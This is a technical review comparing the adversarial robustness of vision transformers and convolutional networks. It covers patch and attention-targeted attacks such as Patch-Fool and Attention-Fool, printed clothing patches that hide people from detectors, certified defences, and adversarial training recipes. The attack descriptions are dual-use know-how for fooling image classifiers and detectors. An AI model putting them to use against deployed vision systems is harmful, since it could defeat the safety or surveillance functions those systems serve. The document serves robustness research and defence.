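Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, built an attack that uses attention in two ways. It first chooses the square whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and all other tokens. It then optimizes the pixels in that square to maximize

$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

where J_CE is the classification loss, p is the chosen token and a_p is the attention that token i pays to it in head h of layer l. The weight α is 0.002. Where the gradients of the two parts conflict, the method adjusts the update so that the attention term does not work against misclassification. ResNets have no attention, so the team chose their squares by the size of the pixel gradients.

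When an attack changed one square patch of the image, a public DeiT-S checkpoint kept 6.3% accuracy and a public ResNet-50 checkpoint kept 24.0%. The same DeiT-S checkpoint did better than the ResNet-50 when PGD perturbed the whole image at a radius of 0.001, with 53.7% accuracy compared with 35.0%.

The attention-based parts of the attack contributed little to this result. Attacking a randomly chosen square with only the classification loss reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%. On the larger DeiT-B, adding the attention term lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%. Without that term, DeiT-B was about as accurate as ResNet-152 (22.6%), but it did worse than ResNet-152 when the attacker could alter two squares.

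Fu and colleagues also limited how many pixels the attacker could change and by how much. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, any values | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| One square, up to 128/255 per value | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One square, up to 8/255 per value | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| About 25 pixels in one square | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 250 pixels in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
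| About 250 pixels anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The attacks in the last two rows can change the same number of pixels, but ResNet-50 is more robust than DeiT-S only when those pixels form one square, and less robust when the attacker can scatter them. The softmax plausibly explains this, because attention grows almost exponentially with the score at first, so one large change to a token can have more effect than many small changes to different tokens.

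The result for small changes is less certain. Gu and colleagues tried a nearly invisible patch, limiting the change to each pixel to about 8/255, and fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. At the same limit, Fu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more robust, with 57.6% accuracy to ResNet-18's 45.3%. Fu and colleagues used a ResNet that lacked DeiT's data augmentation, and they placed the patch where the ResNet was most sensitive. Either difference could explain the reversal.

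### Why ordinary gradients mostly miss the attention weights

Patch-Fool adds up attention weights after the softmax. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that this is the wrong place to attack, for the same reason that ordinary PGD is inefficient against transformers. An attention head computes A(X)XW_V, where X holds the tokens, A(X) the attention weights and W_V the matrix that produces the values. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

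$$\nabla_X\left(A(X)\,X\,W_V\right) = \left[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,\mathbf{1}\right]W_V$$

The first part describes how a change to the tokens shifts the attention weights, and the second describes how it alters the values when the weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues measured both parts in trained ViTs and DeiTs and found that the first was typically about 20 times smaller than the second, except in the last few layers. PGD therefore treats the attention weights as nearly constant and mostly changes what the token contributes rather than how much attention it receives.

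The slope of the softmax can be a misleading guide to the effect of a large change in score. The slope of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is about 0.005 when all 197 scores are equal. At that slope, raising the score by 10 would increase the weight from 0.5% to about 5.6%, but it actually increases to 99%. The slope at 99% is again below 0.01, so it gives an attack on the weights little guidance at either 0.5% or 99%.

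The attack that Lovisotto and colleagues propose, Attention-Fool, works on the scores before the softmax. For one head, with n tokens and target token i*, it maximizes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B_{j i^*}$$

where B_{ji*} is the score that token j gives to the attacker's token. This average keeps a useful gradient however small or large the attention weights are. The attack combines the losses from all heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, so that it can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to mislead, and adds the classification loss. A variant raises only the attention that the class token pays to the attacker's token, because the classifier reads its answer from the class token. The method first rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. This step is essential. Without it, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy instead of 0.1%.

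*Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) describes a more extreme form of the same problem. In the last block of a ViT-B/16, the highest attention score can exceed the second highest by several hundred. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so the gradient through the corresponding attention weights disappears. Jain and Dutta's attack shrinks the scores before computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the PGD accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT from 61.1% to 58.0%. The reported clean accuracy also changes slightly, which suggests that they tested the rescaled network, so part of the drop may not apply to the original one. Either way, the effect on attacks that cover the whole image seems modest.

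### When attention is easy to misdirect

Attention-Fool needs one token to score highly with nearly all the others. To find out when that is possible, Lovisotto and colleagues used random tokens whose features had mean μ and variance 1. They set the query matrix to −w times the identity and the key matrix to w times the identity, and let the attacker change one token. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries had at least 99% of their attention on that token. The attack needed a smaller change when the weight scale w, the number of features or the size of μ was larger.

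Larger weights and more features amplify a given change to the token. One can measure this amplification by the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ (the product of the query and key matrices), which is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this value was about 0.8 at random initialization, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

The mean matters because it separates queries from keys. In the experiment, the queries centre on −wμ and the keys on wμ, so their centres are 2|w||μ| apart in each feature, while their spread does not depend on μ. When μ is near zero, queries and keys overlap, and moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others. A large μ puts all the queries in roughly the same direction from the key, so one movement brings it closer to all of them. Tokens in trained transformers usually have a non-zero mean because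 the normalization before attention adds a learned offset.

For the main experiment, Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16×16 patch, 0.5% of the image, in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one token. The last column uses both momentum, which averages the gradients of recent steps, and the class-token loss:

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
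| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |

The two smallest transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, both fell to 0%, but most of that drop did not require the attention loss. Ordinary PGD had already reduced ViT-T to 0.1%, and improving the search with momentum alone reduced DeiT-T to 1.5%.

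The corner position also favoured ResNet-50. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, but DeiT-B's only from 13.1% to 11.7%. The transformers' weakness also depended on the attacker controlling a whole token. With an 8×8-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of a token, accuracy was 34.7% for ViT-T and 65.3% for DeiT-B.

Stronger evidence that attention itself is a weak point comes from DETR, a network that finds objects in a picture by passing ResNet features through a transformer. Researchers score such networks by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a network finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. With a 64×64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, an attack on the detection loss lowered one DETR model's mAP from 54.4 to 31.8, while one designed only to draw attention to a single token in the first transformer layer lowered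 it to 2.1. Replacing that token with its version from the unaltered picture brought mAP back up to 50.7, which shows that nearly all the damage had passed through one token out of at least 625.

### Sparse attention and patches on clothing

Transformers with restricted attention are also vulnerable. In a deformable transformer, each token attends to only a few places, for example four, and the model computes pointers to those places from the token's own features. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks on ordinary attention fail here, because no token is within reach of all the others, so it attacked the pointers instead. In the most elaborate version, one patch steers the pointers towards a second patch, which holds the pattern that misleads the detector. Changing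 less than 1% of the image reduced detection precision to 0% on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

Swin did well in the tests by Gu and colleagues, but their attack was not designed for windowed attention. Swin may be less robust to an attack that is, since deformable transformers also looked safe until someone designed an attack for them.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, studied patches that someone could print on clothing. They simulated creases, rotation and changes of lighting while optimizing the patches, then attacked four ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned to tell people from other objects. The patches hid people from the models in 40% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on how the model had been pretrained. These figures are not comparable with those for attacks on one token, because the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image and so blocked much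 of the person from view. But they show that networks with the same architecture can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to such patches.

### The ranking depends on the attack

A test by Bai and colleagues gave the opposite ranking from the studies of single tokens. They used the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes patches from a fixed dictionary of textures onto the image and adjusts their pattern. With four patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that augmentation was the cause, since only DeiT-S had received heavy augmentation, and retrained ResNet-50 to check:

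| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 52.4% |
| All three | 48.6% |

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, which trains the model to handle foreign patches. When trained with CutMix and RandAugment, ResNet-50 overtook the transformer. With ten adversarial patches, it was still 5.6 points ahead, at 34.5%.

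The experiment shows that augmentation can determine the outcome of such a comparison, but augmentation does not explain the results of Gu and colleagues, because their ResNets were trained with the full DeiT recipe. The texture attack is also fairly weak, since it failed against DeiT-S on nearly half the images despite covering up to 20 times the area of a single token.

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, chose which tokens to attack by saliency, a measure of how strongly each token affects the output. They found transformers more sensitive than convolutional networks, and ResNets kept up to about 30 percentage points more accuracy when one token changed. A later version, *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, also finds transformers more sensitive.

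Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched more thoroughly. They tried 196 patch positions that each cover exactly one token and 169 centred where four tokens meet. For each image, they ran 20 steps of APGD at every position, then another 480 steps at the most promising fifth. Their loss had no attention term. It was the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one, which does not vanish when the network is very confident.

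An image counted as misclassified if the patch fooled the model at any position. On 1,000 images, accuracy under attack was 0.0% for DeiT-S, 1.2% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for XCiT-S. XCiT-S, the most robust of the three, is a transformer, but its attention works between feature channels rather than patches. The same optimizer and loss reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with the patch fixed in the top left corner, where Attention-Fool had reduced it to 13.1%.

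That last result suggests that DeiT-B had looked more robust than ViT-B mainly because it was harder to attack. DeiT-B's query and key matrices have larger singular values than ViT-B's, which should make its attention easier to misdirect. Lovisotto and colleagues also found that less of its gradient passes through the attention weights in the last layers, and they linked such small gradients to less effective patches.

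Lining up the results for DeiT-S and an ordinary ResNet-50 shows how the gap changes. The figures from Gu and colleagues are shares of the images that both networks had classified correctly:

| Study | Position of the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | not chosen for its effect | 38.5% | 69.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | chosen once, by attention or gradient | 6.3% | 24.0% |
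| Croce and Hein | best of 365 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The ResNet's lead shrinks from 31 points to 18 and then to one. Training also differs between the rows, but the position of the patch probably explains much of the change. A ResNet resists a patch in many positions, so an attacker who cannot choose the position fails fairly often. But nearly every image has some position where the ResNet fails, and a thorough search finds it. Transformers are more vulnerable when the patch is in a given position or the attacker's search is limited. With standard training, neither network is usefully robust against the strongest attack.

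Adversarial training changes the order again. Croce and Hein ran the same attack on networks that had trained on ℓ∞ examples at 4/255 and had never seen an adversarial patch:

| Network | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 21.9% |
| DeiT-S | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, retrained by Croce and Hein | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, from Bai and colleagues | 14.5% |

DeiT-S now beats both versions of ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, matches it. Fu and colleagues found a smaller difference between adversarially trained networks. With one changed square, DeiT-Ti kept 22.5% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 23.5%. With two, DeiT-Ti kept 6.3% and ResNet-18 kept 11.6%. Neither family has a consistent advantage in these tests, and ℓ∞ training improves robustness far more than choosing one family over the other.

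### Guarantees against patches

After Shao and colleagues computed guaranteed minimums for ℓ2 changes, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) computed them for patches in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. Their method hides all of the image except a vertical column 19 pixels wide and has the network classify what remains. It repeats this at all 224 column positions and returns the class predicted most often.

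A patch can affect only the columns that it touches. For a patch of m×m pixels and columns of width b, that is at most Δ = m + b − 1 columns. In the worst case each of them switches its vote from the correct class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore certain to survive if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

where n_c is the number of votes for class c. For a 32×32 patch, about 2% of the image, Δ is 50, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. A result of 165 votes to 59 would qualify, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

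These are the results on ImageNet, with the time needed to classify 1,024 images:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed, 2% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |

The transformers are faster because they can skip tokens that are completely hidden. A 19-pixel column touches two or three columns of the token grid, so the network processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. Position embeddings still encode where those tokens belong, and skipping the rest hardly affects accuracy. A convolutional network has to process the blank area too. Salman and colleagues reduced the time for ViT-B to 3.2 seconds by testing only every tenth column position, and still guaranteed 36.9% accuracy. A ResNet-50 without the defence takes 0.67 seconds.

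ViT-S's guaranteed lead of 13 points over ResNet-50 does not depend on the strength of the attack, but it applies only when the networks are used with the defense. The lead comes from the transformers' ability to recognize an image from a narrow strip, which resembles the tolerance of missing patches that Naseer and colleagues found in 2021. Salman and colleagues compared the ViTs only with ResNets, so a newer convolutional network such as ConvNeXt might narrow the lead in accuracy, though it could not drop the hidden squares of the image as a ViT does.

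## How to train transformers on adversarial examples

Bai and colleagues reported a tie between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, but only after they changed how they trained the transformer. Adversarial training with DeiT's usual recipe left it with about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, and one change to the recipe raised this to about 44%. Other teams then looked for better recipes, but their advice conflicts. Some recommend light augmentation and others heavy, some SGD and others AdamW. Differences in the state of the network when adversarial training began explain much of the conflict.

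Bai and colleagues blamed the collapse on over-regularization. DeiT's recipe distorts each training image at random (RandAugment) and mixes it with others (MixUp and CutMix). Adversarial training then perturbs the resulting images, and the team concluded that DeiT-S could not learn from images altered in both ways. They therefore started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion level from 1 to 9.

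The augmentation still reached full strength, so the problem must have been in the first epochs. A later attempt by Debenedetti and colleagues supports this. They trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the start, and it did not collapse, though it reached only 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect it avoided collapse because their learning rate took ten epochs to reach its peak instead of five. Heavy augmentation seems to make the start of training fragile, and other settings then determine whether training fails.

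### The light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues went further and asked whether adversarial training needs heavy augmentation at all. They first trained 32 small models on 100 ImageNet classes, then tested the best settings on the full dataset. These are the results for XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, as they added one change at a time:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
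|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Radius grows over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Light augmentation as well | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Ten times the weight decay as well | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation means random crops, flips and small colour changes. The team raised weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, from 0.05 to 0.5. They suggest that stronger weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization that heavy augmentation had provided.

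The growing radius helped little on the full dataset, although on 100 classes it raised the accuracy of a 3-million-parameter XCiT under APGD-CE from 30.5% to 34.9%. It may therefore matter more for networks that are hard to train. The small experiments also tested all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations. Accuracy was 39.2% with none of them and 35.4% with all four. Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle, seemed harmless in that test but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on the full dataset.

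The same recipe also helped other architectures, though by very different amounts:

| Network | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 44.44% |

PoolFormer was trained with the old weight decay because the new one made training extremely unstable. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, is also hard to train this way, so attention is not the only cause.

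Which family is more robust also depends on the training recipe. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S both fall below that with the usual recipe and above it with the light one. Someone who simply added PGD to the usual recipe from standard training would have concluded that transformers are less robust. In standard training, XCiT-S12 is more accurate with the usual recipe (80.5%) than with the light one (79.0%).

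The light recipe helps against ℓ2 attacks as well as ℓ∞ attacks. It raised the accuracy of XCiT-S12 under AutoAttack from 29.4% to 39.9% when the model was trained and tested at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The recipe's benefit also carried over to four smaller datasets after further adversarial training, with gains of 1.2 to 5.5 points.

### Why heavy augmentation cost robustness

XCiT-S12 had almost the same clean accuracy with heavy and light augmentation, but its robust accuracy was more than nine points lower with heavy augmentation. This suggests that the heavily augmented adversarial images were not simply too hard for it to learn from, since that should have lowered clean accuracy too. The 3-million-parameter XCiT did lose ten points of clean accuracy with heavy augmentation, so difficulty may explain its result.

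Debenedetti and colleagues have another explanation, which concerns the attack used in training. They generated each training example with a single step, and a single step may come nowhere near the worst permitted change. To measure the shortfall, they compared the loss after k steps with the loss after 200:

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

Here δ_k is the perturbation that k steps of PGD find. If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then d₁ is −0.1, and the short attack is nearly as strong as the long one. A value of −0.5 would mean that the examples used to train the network produce only half the loss of the ones used to test it.

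Throughout training, one-step attacks were more effective against XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than against ResNet-50 with GELU. They were also effective against ConvNeXt-T, but extremely ineffective against an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation. That network apparently learned to withstand one-step attacks without becoming robust to multi-step ones, which resembles a mild form of catastrophic overfitting. This would also explain why its clean accuracy held up. However, the evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks. A direct test would be to train the heavily augmented XCiT on stronger attacks and check whether the gap closes.

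### Is AutoAttack reliable on transformers?

A gain of 13 points is reason to check whether the new recipe merely makes gradients useless to an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues looked for the usual signs and found none. As they raised the test radius, XCiT-S12's accuracy fell steadily and reached about zero at 16/255. PGD attacks from 20 random starting points ended at nearly the same loss, as they did on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the loss stopped rising after about 100 steps.

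In their other check, Square Attack fooled the network on none of the 2,345 images that had survived the two APGD attacks. Those images are 46.9% of the 5,000, but the team reports 41.78% for XCiT-S12 and does not explain the difference. They may have run the check on a different network. The steady decline with radius does not depend on that count and is good evidence that the attack works.

### Small datasets: pretraining, clipping and the optimizer

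Mo and colleagues tuned their training recipe for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette mainly on pretrained ViT-B and Swin-B models, using ten attack steps and mostly 40 epochs.

Pretraining mattered most. A ViT-B trained from random weights reached about 30% robust accuracy even on its CIFAR-10 training images, so it was underfitting. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k was no better. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar effect with XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 39.5% after adversarial training from random weights and 56.1% with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. Adding synthetic images without pretraining closed about half of that gap.

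Even a pretrained transformer could fail within the first few updates. Mo and colleagues saw the gradients of ViT-B explode at the very beginning, after which the network stayed at 10% accuracy, the rate of random guessing. Gradient clipping, which rescales any gradient whose length exceeds 1, prevented this:

| Network | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | Imagenette, no clipping | Imagenette, clipping |
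|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.0% | 48.3% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| DeiT-S | 10.0% | 47.3% | 10.0% | 60.2% |
| Swin-B | 44.9% | 45.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 49.2% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

Swin-B uses attention too, so the instability belongs to plain ViTs in this setting rather than to attention in general.

The team's results on augmentation fall between the two camps. MixUp and CutMix together raised ViT-B from 48.3% to 49.1% on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment made it worse. Doubling training to 80 epochs did not help and may have hurt.

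Their preference for SGD over AdamW is harder to reconcile with the work on ImageNet. ResNet's recipe, which uses SGD, had cost DeiT-S more than eight points under PGD-100 in the tests by Bai and colleagues. They pointed out that the gradients of attention layers are very uneven in size, which AdamW compensates for and SGD does not. Yet Mo and colleagues obtained these accuracies under AutoAttack:

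| Optimizer and learning rate | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.2% | 66.8% | 45.2% | 72.4% |
| AdamW, stepwise | 46.8% | 59.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.9% | 66.6% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| SGD, stepwise | 49.1% | 67.0% | 46.9% | 74.6% |

With a suitable schedule for each optimizer, SGD leads by about two points in three of the four columns and is level in the other. Some of this lead could come from the different weight decays (0.3 for AdamW and 0.0001 for SGD). The ImageNet result differs in that DeiT-S started from random weights and Bai and colleagues changed the augmentation along with the optimizer. A pretrained transformer has already learned useful attention weights, so it has less left to learn with SGD. The evidence therefore supports SGD only for short adversarial training of pretrained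 networks on small datasets.

### Masking part of the attack

Mo and colleagues also proposed two methods that use the transformer's structure. Both start training with a weakened attack and restore its strength over the first 5 to 20 epochs.

Attention Random Dropping acts on the gradients that the attack follows. The gradient reaches a block's input z both through the attention layer A and through the shortcut around it. The method multiplies the attention part by a random switch u:

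$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i'}\left(u_i\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial z_{i-1}} + 1\right)$$

where f_i is the rest of block i and z_i′ is its input. The switch is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and p falls steadily from 1 to 0. In a standard ViT the classifier reads the class token, which receives information about the image only through attention. At p = 1 the attack therefore has no gradient to follow, and the network trains on little more than random noise.

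Perturbation Random Masking resets the perturbation to zero on a random share of the patches before each attack step, and that share also falls from 1 to 0 during training. When every patch is reset before each step, ten steps of 2/255 leave a change of only 2/255, a quarter of the permitted radius. Both methods thus have an effect similar to the growing radius of Debenedetti and colleagues, although they work through patches and attention.

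The gains from using both depend on how badly training went without them:

| Network and dataset | Without masking | With both methods |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| DeiT-Ti, Imagenette | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| ConViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 34.2% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet, 10 epochs | 28.8% | 34.6% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet, 10 epochs | 37.9% | 38.6% |

ConViT, a ViT whose attention layers start out behaving like convolutions, trained poorly without a gentle start and normally with one. Where training already worked, the methods added a point or less. The team chose the length of the masking phase separately for each network and method, and picking the best of four settings can produce gains of that size on its own. They did not compare masking with simply growing the radius, so it is unclear whether the transformer-specific design adds anything.

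*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) also proposes two stages of adversarial training and reports better robustness and generalization across several ViT variants and training methods. The proposal is based on Gradient Path Masking, an analysis of how information flows through a ViT, which showed that the shortcut path is a major bottleneck that gives attackers useful information. In their early layers, adversarially trained ViTs also relied more on relations between distant patches than between neighbouring ones. The paper suggests that this may make ViTs incompatible with hybrid designs that build in the local bias of convolutions. That cannot hold for every hybrid, because convolutional stems make adversarially trained ViTs more robust.

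### Dropping tokens to save time

Adversarial training multiplies the cost of a network that is already expensive. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, cut that cost by processing fewer tokens. For p tokens of d numbers each, they count the operations in one block as

$$\underbrace{4pd^2 + 2p^2d + pd}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{8pd^2 + pd}_{\text{MLP}}$$

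The p² term comes from comparing every token with every other, which is the usual reason given for why transformers need so much computation. In ViT-B, where d = 768 and p = 197, that term makes up only about 4% of the total. Total computation is therefore nearly proportional to the number of tokens, so removing 40% of them cuts it by about 40%.

During training, the method removes the tokens that receive the least attention. At each layer, it adds up the attention each token receives, averaged over the heads, and keeps the top 90% of tokens and always the class token. Over 12 layers, the share of tokens in use falls from 100% to 90%, then 81%, and eventually 31%, for an average of 60%. Most of the dropped tokens show background. At test time, the network uses all its tokens again.

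For ViT-B on ImageNet, training took this many hours on eight GPUs and gave these accuracies under PGD-100:

| Tokens used in training | Hours | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| Random 40% of patches dropped | 55 | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| Least-attended tokens dropped | 56 | 51.1% | 34.8% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that attention-guided dropping works because the attack depends on accurate gradients, and tokens that receive little attention contribute little to those gradients.

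Surprisingly, a network can become more robust when it trains on less information. Part of the reason may be that ordinary training went badly. One-step training with all tokens, repeated three times, was very unstable and occasionally fell to zero accuracy. Dropping tokens, even at random, made training more stable. On ViT-S, attention-guided dropping saved about as much time but lost 0.4 points at 4/255.

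Wu and colleagues also trained from random initialization with DeiT's heavy augmentation. Their ViT-S with all tokens had 33.8% accuracy under PGD-100, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues reached 37.9% with the same architecture under the stronger AutoAttack. The saving in computation should carry over to better training recipes, but the small gain in robustness may not if it came from stabilizing an unstable recipe.

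### Heavy augmentation from a trained start

Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation without the early failures by starting adversarial training from a network that had already completed standard training on ImageNet, as Mo and colleagues had done for smaller datasets. Such a network is not robust, but it can already recognize heavily augmented pictures, so it only has to learn to handle the perturbations.

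They added the changes one at a time, with two attack steps at 4/255. Accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Recipe | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Start from a standardly trained network | 39.1% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 39.2% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 44.2% | 48.6% |

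The first two networks have the same layout, but one uses attention and the other uses convolutions. Their accuracies are almost identical at every step, so a network's response to the recipe seems to depend more on its layout than on its token mixer. Both gained more than ConvNeXt-T did from starting with trained weights, and neither gained from heavy augmentation within 50 epochs.

When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. The two teams' results therefore differ only because Singh and colleagues started from trained weights in their other runs. The number of attack steps is a less likely explanation, because with trained starting weights and heavy augmentation, a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two.

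Whether heavy augmentation is actually better is a separate matter, and the answer depends on the network. Singh and colleagues compared three levels over 50 epochs, using versions with convolutional stems:

| Augmentation | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Light, as in Debenedetti and colleagues | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Heavy | 44.0% | 47.5% |

Heavier augmentation clearly helps ConvNeXt-T, but ViT-S performs about the same at all three augmentation levels. Singh and colleagues argue that ViTs need longer training before heavy augmentation helps, and ViT-S did gain almost five points when trained for 300 epochs. But they did not report a 300-epoch run with light augmentation, which might have gained just as much, so it is still unclear whether heavy augmentation helps small transformers.

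Longer training helped on ImageNet but not in the CIFAR-10 tests by Mo and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the 80-epoch runs augmented them only lightly. Training longer on so few images makes overfitting more likely, while ImageNet with heavy augmentation provides far more variety.

The advice on weight decay reverses when training starts from pretrained weights and uses heavy augmentation. In that setting, raising the decay from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2% and ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. The same increase added three points in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that heavy augmentation already provided enough regularization, so the stronger decay added too much. Another is that strong decay erases the pretrained weights. At the peak learning rate of 0.001 and about 920 updates per epoch, a decay of 0.5 would shrink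 the weights by 37% in one epoch if the gradients did not oppose it, compared with less than 5% for a decay of 0.05.

Starting from pretrained weights also saves computation, at least for anyone who can download them. Singh and colleagues brought ConvNeXt-T to 46.5% robust accuracy with 150 passes per image, counting one pass for each attack step and one for each weight update. Debenedetti and colleagues used 220 passes to reach 44.4%. These counts exclude the standard training that came first. Again, pretraining on ImageNet-21k brought no clear benefit, changing robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points.

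### A theory of overfitting

These recipes mostly deal with networks that fit their training data too poorly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the opposite case, in which a network fits its adversarial training examples almost perfectly. Such overfitting is benign if the network still classifies new examples well.

Their proof needs a much simpler world than ImageNet. An image consists of M patches. The first holds one of two fixed signals, μ₊ or μ₋, which determines the class, and the others hold Gaussian noise at right angles to both signals. The network is one attention layer followed by fixed output weights:

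$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\left(x_l^{T} W_Q W_K^{T} X^{T}\right) X\, W_V\, w_O$$

The model has no position embeddings and no separate MLP. The attacker may perturb each patch by up to τ in ℓ2 norm, and training uses the exact worst-case perturbation instead of PGD's approximation.

What happens depends on τ compared with the length of the signal, ‖μ‖. If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the length of a query, the network learns to attend to the signal much as it would without an attack. If τ is larger but still below ‖μ‖, the attack cancels what attention would have learned. All patches keep nearly equal weight, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. That model can still succeed, but it needs M times as many updates and a stronger signal or more data. In both cases the error under attack is at most

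$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right)$$

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent shrinks to a quarter, so a bound of 0.03% without an attack becomes about 13.5% with one. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, an attacker can disguise one class as the other, and every classifier has an error of at least 25%.

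Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with at most 22 training examples. As predicted, robust accuracy was high where the number of examples times SNR² was large enough and low elsewhere. They found the same pattern when they added noise to real images from datasets including CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

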